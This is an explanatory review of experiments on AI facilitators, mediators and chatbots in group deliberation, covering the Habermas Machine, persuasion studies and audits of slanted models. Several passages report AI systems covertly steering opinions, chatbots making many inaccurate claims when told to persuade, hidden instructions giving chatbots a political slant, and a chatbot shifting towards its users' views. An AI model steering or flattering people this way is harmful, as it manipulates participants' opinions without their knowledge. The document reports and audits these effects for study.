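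If the effect is real, it involved little money. An average charity gets a third of each budget, so losing 5.5 percentage points means losing about a sixth of its share. Ignoring the extra weight for groups that agreed, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the second experiment distributed. The fund received $838, slightly more than an equal ninth. In a city's participatory budget, the same percentages would amount to much more money.

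It is also unclear whether the effect would carry over to a deliberative poll. A discussion longer than five minutes would give participants more time to question a summary, but it would also give the facilitator more chances to repeat itself. Because the experiments had no human facilitators, they can't show whether a person would have steered the groups more or less than the AI did.

The evidence that facilitators increased trust is weaker than the evidence that they steered the outcome. According to the paper's abstract, participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome, but the published questionnaire has no question about trust. The closest questions show no benefit from facilitation. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with or without a facilitator, and ratings of feeling heard and of the group's effectiveness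 were 0.1 lower with one. Participants did prefer facilitated discussions in the experiments. Even higher trust would not show that the process was fair, since people can trust an unfair process.

An organiser can run a better test of steering in a pilot by randomly assigning groups to the planned facilitator, a differently worded one or none. The organiser chooses in advance which proposals to compare and treats each group as one observation. If the average answer depends on which facilitator a group had, the facilitator has influenced the result. It is harder to tell whether that influence was for the better, but experiments using questions with a correct answer can help.

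### When the group has a right answer to find

In a hidden profile task, researchers give each member of a group different facts about several options. Nobody can be sure which option is best from their own facts, but the group can identify it if its members share what they know. Groups often fail because they talk mostly about the facts everyone already has.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had to choose a city to host a sporting event. With each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, the best city scored 6, the second-best scored 2 and the worst scored 0. The researchers distributed the facts so that the second-best city looked most attractive to every participant.

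In one experiment, some groups had no help and others saw a single message asking them to share information. The rest had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, who was instructed to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds. It increased information sharing, mainly by getting the least active members to participate more, but neither kind of facilitator significantly affected the decision. The human facilitators were untrained participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about professional facilitators.

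A different design had better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. The best candidate was the one with four "exceptional" ratings, since the other two had three each.

GPT-5 read each new message and scored how useful three kinds of intervention would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the system sent that intervention. In some groups everyone saw the interventions, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

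Both versions raised the share of correct decisions from 32.6% to 56.5%, where a decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. This definition matters, because the facilitators also made groups more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate. Córdova and colleagues report that effect as odds ratios, from which one can work out the numbers of groups:

| Condition | Groups | Unanimous | Unanimous and correct | Unanimous and wrong |
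|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 46 | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Private messages | 46 | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Messages to the whole group | 46 | 38 | 26 | 12 |

Among unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one. The main benefit was therefore that more groups agreed, and they were about as accurate as groups that agreed without a facilitator. This matters because each member's own facts favoured a different candidate, so a facilitator that just hurried people into agreement would have produced many more wrong answers.

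Some evidence suggests that better information contributed. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 of the privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 in groups with a shared facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase over having no facilitator, yet they made as many correct decisions as groups with a shared one.

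Córdova and colleagues also worked out which members had seen enough facts by the end to identify the best candidate. The two facilitated conditions produced 22 more correct decisions than the unfacilitated groups. Of these, 17 came from groups in which at least one member had not seen enough. That member may have sensibly relied on someone who had seen more, or just gone along with the others. A correct group decision therefore doesn't prove that every member understood the reasons for it.

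The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to better AI. In the task about cities, everyone's facts favoured the same wrong option, while in the hiring task one member's facts pointed to the right candidate. The hiring facilitator also had help that few organisers could provide. It wasn't given the candidates' ratings, but the shared version had a list of which member had information on each topic, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. The example summary in its instructions counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was how participants were supposed to decide.

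Other participants can't check a facilitator's private messages, which is a further problem for public deliberation. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight measures, and one person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". The Stanford platform's private prompts to quiet participants should be examined for the same problem.

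These experiments can distinguish help from mere influence because they have a right answer, which the researchers set before anyone spoke and which doesn't depend on the facilitator's judgement. Facilitation has probably informed groups if more of them choose the best candidate after hearing more of the facts, and it has misled them if they become more confident in a worse candidate.

No split between women's rights and clean oceans is correct in that sense. A group that gives 5.5 points less to the Global Fund for Women may have heard a good argument about where money does the most good, or may have followed a number that the facilitator kept repeating, and the allocation would be the same either way. Organisers can test whether participants learned relevant facts, such as how each charity spends its money, but a higher score wouldn't show that those facts caused the change in allocation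 or that the new split was better.

Techniques that are harmless in the hiring task may also steer participants when the question is about values. A facilitator that argues against the consensus has to choose which alternative to defend. In the hiring task, the group can check a bad suggestion against the ratings and reject it. But in a discussion about recording strangers with AI glasses, a facilitator that always defended the more permissive option when groups leaned towards strict rules would keep pushing them towards permissiveness. Organisers who use this technique should have the facilitator challenge agreement on either side equally often, and keep a record of what it defended.

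### Comparing automated and human moderators

Stanford's automated moderator does less than these facilitators, mainly managing the queue, the agenda and uncivil language. Its largest test in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* was a 2021 American deliberative poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change.

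Comparison with the control group helps show that the event changed opinions, but it can't isolate the automated moderator's effect because every participant had the same moderator. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in earlier projects had rated human moderators. But those projects involved different people and events, and the ratings measure satisfaction rather than neutrality.

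*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment that made a fairer comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 671 people to deliberate online with the automated moderator, online with human moderators, or face to face with human moderators. Participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. The researchers otherwise used the same procedures in all three settings.

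According to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, opinions moved the same way in all three settings. For example, support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lower fuel taxes fell. Kimmo Grönlund, one of the researchers, concluded that the type of setting didn't seem to affect opinions significantly. This is the best available evidence that replacing human moderators with Stanford's system doesn't change which way a deliberative poll moves opinions.

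The experiment doesn't show that the process as a whole was neutral. All three settings used the same briefing materials and discussion rules, so a slant in either would have shifted views in the same direction in all three. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't mean that the settings had equal effects. An organiser would want to know how large a difference the experiment could have missed, since a few points can decide a close question.

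The human and automated moderators also worked on different platforms. The online human moderators used Zoom, while the automated one used its own platform, with a queue and timed turns. If the queue helped quiet participants and the absence of a human moderator discouraged them, the two effects could have cancelled out. To isolate the moderator's effect, researchers could have people moderate some groups on the Stanford platform and the software moderate others. They could also add groups in which a language model summarises the discussion, to test whether the shifts in the charity experiments also occur when people have a whole weekend to talk.

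## Letting an AI write the group's statement

An AI mediator does more than a facilitator that summarises. The best-tested one is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and tested it in Britain in 2023 with 5,734 participants, as they report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

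Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine turns these opinions, which average 65 words, into several draft statements. Participants rate and rank the drafts, then each privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine produces revised drafts, and the group ranks those too. Finally, participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

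One model writes 16 candidate statements, and a second, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person in the group would rank them. The system uses these predictions to pick a winner in a simulated election. It runs several of these elections, and people vote only on the winning statements.

### An election with three people

Suppose Ana, Chloe and Ben are discussing AI glasses, and the model writes three candidates:

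- **Command:** The glasses should record only when the wearer tells them to.
- **Consent:** The glasses should record in private homes only if everyone present agrees.
- **Courtesy:** People should use the glasses in ways that respect others.

The second model reads their opinions and predicts these rankings:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Command | Courtesy | Consent |
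| Chloe | Command | Courtesy | Consent |
| Ben | Consent | Courtesy | Command |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Command beats both Consent and Courtesy by two votes to one, so it wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no candidate beats all the others. The method then compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win.

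The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which language models often produce. If the model wrote two versions of Command, Ana and Chloe might rank different versions first. Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie between the two versions and Consent. Under the Schulze method, both versions would still beat Consent and Courtesy, so one of the two versions would win.

### What the original experiments found

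The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups, 439 participants in total, and randomly choosing one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

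The machine did modestly better than amateurs. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated its statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further samples totaling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had 245 other people write critiques and then rank drafts, some of which used the critiques and some of which ignored them. The drafts that used the critiques ranked higher.

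Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

A comparison sample of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement didn't change. This suggests that seeing other views alone doesn't explain the convergence. However, the comparison groups also skipped the critique stage, so they had less chance to reconsider the question. When a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged in a similar way, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

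The researchers estimated the minority's influence on the text by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations and placing them on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques, so the revised statements gave them more than their proportional share. The measure is rough, since a text's position on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. It also can't show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons, only which side it leans towards.

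Although the mediator's revised statements gave minorities extra weight, participants' opinions tended to move towards the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions without expert testimony. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. According to the article's summary, bias in the AI did not cause these shifts. The evidence is that groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way (p = 0.152). But the estimate was positive, with a margin of error from roughly −0.03 to 0.25, so the test does not rule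 out some influence. Every group used the machine, so there was no comparison group without it.

These percentages describe a system built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute the statements' high ratings mainly to the simulated election, and note that the small, specially trained prediction model outperformed a much larger general-purpose one. An organiser who asks a modern chatbot to "find common ground" gets better prose than Chinchilla's but skips the simulated election, which seems to have mattered most.

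### Four places where steering can enter

A fair election can't correct a biased list of candidate statements. If all 16 statements favour control by the wearer, the winner will too. The original system excluded exact duplicates but had no mechanism to make the candidates cover the group's range of views.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on a similar task, summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions, and found that they consistently underrepresented minority positions. Organisers can check for this by publishing the candidate statements that lost and asking people from each side whether the list includes one they would have wanted.

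A single error in the predicted preferences can change which statement wins. In the example, suppose the model swaps Chloe's top two choices, wrongly predicting that she prefers Courtesy to Command. Courtesy then beats both rivals by two votes to one. The group gets a platitude instead of a rule about recording, and never learns that Command was the real favourite.

Such errors are likely. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people wrote an opinion and then judged summaries of other people's views. When general-purpose models predicted a test set of these judgements from the opinions, the correlation between predicted and actual judgements never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model trained for the task averaged about 0.48. People's ratings are somewhat erratic, so no model could reach 1, but these results are weak support for replacing votes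 with predictions.

Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. A small group could also rank a handful of varied candidate statements directly, without predictions.

**The voting rule.** Command wins even though Ben ranks it last. A rule that considers only the unhappiest member would choose Courtesy, because nobody ranks it last. Researchers tried such a rule in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, as well as one that gave everyone equal weight. Both rules are defensible, but they protect minorities to different degrees. Organisers should choose the rule before seeing any opinions, and report whether another common rule would have produced a different winner.

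Vague, polite statements do well under the minority-friendly rule because they commit nobody to anything. Tessler and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as groups get larger, since a system that maximises agreement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, looked for this trade-off on a platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements on behalf of their users. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. The results are partly simulated, because AI agents supplied the rankings and two other AI models judged the statements.

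| Method | Chosen over a plain AI summary (GPT judge / Claude judge) | How actionable, from 1 to 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The first column of scores shows how often the judge rated the statement as representing an agent's user better than the plain summary did. Both judges rated the specific statements as much more actionable. The GPT judge rated them as far less representative, but the Claude judge's ratings showed only a small difference, so it is unclear how much representativeness a group gives up by being specific. Human ratings would be the obvious next step.

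Organisers can test for vagueness by asking participants to apply the statement to concrete cases. If all three members endorse Courtesy but disagree about whether it allows recording at a dinner party, the statement is vague enough to hide their disagreement about the policy.

### Common ground, or acceptance of a default?

Tessler and colleagues define common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A statement of common ground can also record disagreement, such as by saying the group agrees on privacy but is split on who should enforce it. This goal is reasonable, but it means a high rating for the statement isn't evidence that participants hold the view it expresses. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection to the goal itself, Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation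 should aim at consensus, so optimising for consensus may conflict with the theory that inspired the machine's name.

In the 2023 experiments, participants said in two-thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This could be because they had found real common ground. It could also be because the group statement was polished and about twice as long as the few sentences they had written in five minutes, and because they had since read other people's ideas.

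A study of AI writing assistance gives reason to doubt such self-reports. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

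To readers who didn't know that AI was involved, the writers' opinions seemed more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident by 7.8 points, in the version written with AI. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning a new sample of writers about this didn't change how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers had a model generate several versions and select the one it predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. They apparently liked some qualities that came with the distortion, such as confidence and clarity. A mediator that selects drafts based on approval might select distorted ones for the same reason, although a group statement is more likely to blur opinions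 than to exaggerate them.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred drafts that incorporated their critiques over drafts that ignored them, so they did not accept just any fluent text. It remains unknown whether they would have been equally happy with a draft that reached a different conclusion.

An experiment could test this by preparing two drafts for each group that score about equally well in the simulated election but lean in opposite directions. Half the groups, chosen at random, would start from the draft that leans one way, and half from the draft that leans the other. If both halves reached the same position after their critiques, that position didn't depend on the starting text. If each half endorsed a revision of the draft it received, the draft would have acted as a default. Other groups could write a statement without an AI draft, with the same time for critiques,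 to show what the draft adds.

Simulated participants would be a poor substitute for real ones in such a test, because a mediator tested only on them would look far better at producing agreement than it is. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) re-ran 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents that started from the participants' own answers. In the closest comparisons, the AI groups' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the human groups' rate.

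### When AI edits or explains people's messages

Software can also influence a deliberation by helping people write their own opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University. In the first, with 1,485 participants, some people wrote about standardised testing with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to favour such testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than those of people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

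The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the tool's position, and warning people about the bias made no difference. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced. The researchers measured only short-term effects and had made the tools biased on purpose, so the results don't establish how an ordinary assistant affects opinions.

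Help with wording doesn't always change opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed. An assistant that adjusts tone may therefore be safer than one that supplies arguments, though organisers should still check its edits for bias.

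Such slants can appear without anyone intending them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine language models to improve real social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. Software scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics, the models shifted posts in a consistent direction, such as towards feminism and against atheism. The direction didn't always match the opinion a model gave when asked, so asking a model for its views is a poor way to predict how it will edit.

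Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to explore what happens when people keep reading and responding to edited posts. Each person's opinion is a mixture of their starting opinion and what others appear to think:

new opinion = λ × (starting opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average opinion that others appear to hold)

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI changes how each opinion appears by pulling it towards a fixed point ν:

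apparent opinion = m × (real opinion) + (1 − m) × ν

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by

(bias from editing everyone's starting opinion once) × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5 and the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards 1, so that m = 0.9 and ν = 1. A single edit raises the average by 0.05. If λ is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9, and the average opinion settles at about 0.64. If people are more stubborn, with λ at 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the final shift is smaller than the one from a single edit.

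The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing biases they had measured in one of the models. The long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The users' opinions, stubbornness and influence on one another were simulated, and no experiment has shown a shift of this size in people. The multiplier can also be large because the one-off bias was tiny, so it doesn't mean that opinions moved noticeably.

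A weekend deliberation has little time for this kind of feedback, but bias could also accumulate if the text passes through the mediator several times. To include 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters, which would take three passes. With the invented numbers above, and no corrections from participants, three passes would move a position from 0.5 to about 0.64. Participants should therefore be able to criticise the statement at every level, and organisers should compare the final text with the original opinions as well as with the previous draft.

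The mediator's instructions need testing too. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X, formerly Twitter, in which the AI model Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's added claims, as classified by another AI model, supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers didn't measure any effect on readers. They removed the platform's instructions one at a time and traced most of the gap to a line that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Organisers can run the same test on a mediator before an event, using opinions from a pilot group, and publish the instructions with the results.

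## Having participants talk with an AI one to one

Organisers can also give each participant a private conversation with an AI, either to prepare for the group discussion or to replace it. Researchers have tried three designs. In the first, the AI discusses the topic as an ordinary chatbot would, supplying facts and arguments. In the second, it mostly asks questions and leaves the reasoning to the participant. In the third, it follows instructions to move the participant towards a particular position.

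### Talking with an ordinary chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots, using 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. A total of 4,088 people rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or one of four other models from 2025, and rated the proposals again. The researchers' only instruction to the models in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. A quarter of the participants, chosen at random, talked about travel instead, as the control group.

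Conversations with AI about policy tended to raise support more for proposals that had gained more support in a deliberative poll (p = 0.02 for the general political proposals and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). The travel conversations showed no such pattern. About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the AI had changed their views. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some more compelling and enjoyable than others.

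Opinions did not come together as they had in the polls:

| Change in | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion on political proposals (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread of opinion on proposals about chatbots (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so some of the increase may come from people answering the same questions twice. The evidence that the conversations did not reduce disagreement is stronger than the evidence that they increased it.

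Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, found something similar in an experiment with 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot that had its own position. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position shifted towards theirs, especially when it had personal information about them. If a chatbot agrees with everyone, supporters and opponents have little reason to move closer together.

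Another possibility is that people in private conversations had no group to conform to. If so, some of the convergence in the polls was conformity, and the lack of conformity in private conversations would be an advantage of using the AI.

### What a match with deliberative polls shows

Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls as their standard because people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair way to discuss it. They argue that if an AI shifts opinions the way a deliberative poll does, there is some initial reason to consider its influence acceptable.

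This comparison cannot show whether the polls steer people. If a poll's briefing and a chatbot both left out a strong argument against wind power, both would raise support for it, and the match would count in the chatbot's favour. A chatbot that mentioned the argument would do worse in the comparison. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI could sometimes have a better influence than a poll, and recommend investigating large differences one by one.

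Similar shifts can also have different causes. For instance, the models' training data may have included the polls' published results.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue with the AI changed people's views, and that thinking about it independently would not have had the same effect. The control group provides little support for the second claim, because its members spent their time talking about travel and had little opportunity to think about the issue. Asking another group to write down its thoughts on the proposals without an AI could have shown how much thinking alone contributes.

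A correlation can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Suppose a poll changed support for three proposals by +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2 points, and a chatbot changed it by +1.0, +0.6 and +0.2. The correlation would be perfect, because the chatbot's figure is always 0.4 higher, yet the chatbot would have raised support for a proposal that lost support in the poll. Organisers who use this benchmark should look at each proposal separately, especially any that affect the AI's maker. This matters here because about half the proposals were about how chatbots should behave.

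### An AI with instructions to persuade

Ordinary chatbots moved opinions less than chatbots that researchers had told to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

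The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, while appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the models personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points in total, so withholding it would protect people's privacy but barely limit the AI's influence.

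An AI that persuades people with facts may not be informing them. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so that is roughly one claim every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to examine them all. The claims were also less reliable, with 62% rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

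Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

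By these figures, the most persuasive setup produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 in the average one. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and later models may be more accurate.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Fact-checking is worth doing for its own sake, but it would not stop an AI from steering people with 20 true claims for one side and none for the other.

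The number of claims AI makes may also explain why it can persuade people better than human experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's advantage disappeared when researchers limited its output, and human persuaders who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive. Organisers could set a similar limit to give participants time to question what they read.

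An AI can also steer people towards a position that looks neutral. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, told a chatbot to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on support for Ukraine. Among 811 people, the chatbot reduced the average distance from the middle by 0.39 points relative to a comparison chatbot, and a disguised survey a month later still found an effect.

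The middle option was to keep support at its current level, which is itself a policy position. With different answer options, the same instruction would have moved people towards a different policy. In a deliberation about Ukraine, this chatbot would have steered participants towards the status quo, though public bodies might find a "depolarising" chatbot attractive.

The comparison chatbot was not quite neutral either, because Walter told it to make participants feel validated, strengthen their confidence in their opinions and avoid changing their minds. The 0.39-point effect is therefore the difference between a chatbot that encouraged people to change their views and one that encouraged them to keep them. The effect might have been smaller if the comparison had been a neutral conversation.

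In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, participants received the same arguments by talking with an AI, talking with another person who could earn a dollar by persuading them, or reading a text. Participants enjoyed the AI conversations most, but the three methods did not differ significantly in how far they moved people towards the middle. The experiment had no untreated group, and it excluded people who started at the middle. Random variation in the remaining people's answers would make them look slightly more moderate when asked again, so it is unclear how much any of the methods moderated their views.

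Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But their message was only 200 words long, while Walter's text contained every argument he gave the AI. If the content matters more than the conversation, organisers have good reason to prefer a text, because critics can check all of it beforehand and every participant reads the same thing.

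### Chatbots with a hidden slant

A chatbot can push opinions one way without being told to persuade. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used hidden instructions to give GPT-3.5, now a very old model, a liberal or conservative slant. A third version had no slant. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each used one of these chatbots to learn about obscure political topics and to divide a city's spare funds among four services. They had about five exchanges with it on average.

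The largest changes in the budgets came when the chatbot's slant ran against the participants' own politics. The table shows them in percentage points:

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but they emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. An organiser who searched the transcripts for manipulative language would probably miss this slant. A better check would be to list the considerations the chatbot raised and see which ones it left out.

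Limiting participants to factual questions would not stop a chatbot from shifting their views. On the obscure topics, 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, as if using a search engine, and the conservative chatbot still shifted opinions. Even the neutral chatbot moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. It had refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test, so the fact that a chatbot rarely expresses opinions doesn't guarantee that its explanations are neutral.

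Noticing the slant did not seem to protect people. Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a slanted chatbot correctly said it was biased, and their opinions and budgets shifted about as much as other people's. However, fewer than 200 people had used a slanted chatbot, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. People who noticed the bias may also have had more blatantly slanted conversations, which could have hidden any protection from noticing it. Still, a warning didn't help in the autocomplete experiments at Cornell, so organisers shouldn't rely on warnings to make a slanted chatbot safe.

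Fisher and colleagues recommend educating people about AI, because participants who said they knew more about it than most people seemed slightly less affected. The evidence is thin, because the difference was statistically significant in only one comparison and marginal in two others, and participants rated their own knowledge.

### An AI that mostly asks questions

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could prepare people for a group discussion by helping them examine their own views. The 1,173 American participants each read a short factual text about one of three policies, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition in public. For the next seven minutes, some reflected on the policy with an AI, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then discussed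 the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, without an AI.

The AI had instructions to keep its replies to two or three sentences, never to praise or criticise a participant's position, and not to try to make anyone's views less extreme. If a participant asked for a fact, the AI suggested looking it up.

Groups that had reflected with the AI then had better discussions than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected in writing (d = 0.27). Here d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.31 means about 62% of the AI groups scored higher than the median video group. Written reflection had no detectable effect on the discussions. The AI helped mainly in groups whose members disagreed about the policy at the start.

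Google's Gemma, the language model that had guided the reflections, also scored the quality of the discussions on criteria such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Its scores may therefore be biased towards the style of reasoning it had encouraged. Its total scores correlated reasonably well with human ratings (0.70 across 89 messages), but the correlation was only 0.49 for respecting counterarguments and 0.05 for respecting the groups affected by a policy. The human raters saw just 36 messages from each condition, too few to show whether people would notice the improvement. A stronger test would have people rate whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the AI.

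Participants who reflected with the AI also changed their opinions sooner:

| Average size of change on a seven-point scale | AI reflection | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the reflection stage | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video group's answers changed by 0.24 without any reflection, so the AI added about 0.18 to that baseline. Li and colleagues say the early changes could reflect either careful reconsideration or steering by the AI, but they take the similar totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people.

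But these averages ignore direction. If ten people all moved one point towards allowing facial recognition, the average size of change would be the same as if five moved one point towards it and five moved one point away. The direction of change didn't differ between conditions, which is more reassuring. Even so, each condition had only about 130 people per policy, so the experiment could have missed a small shift in one direction. Li and colleagues warn that a carefully designed "neutral" AI could still subtly steer opinion, and call for open prompts and further audits.

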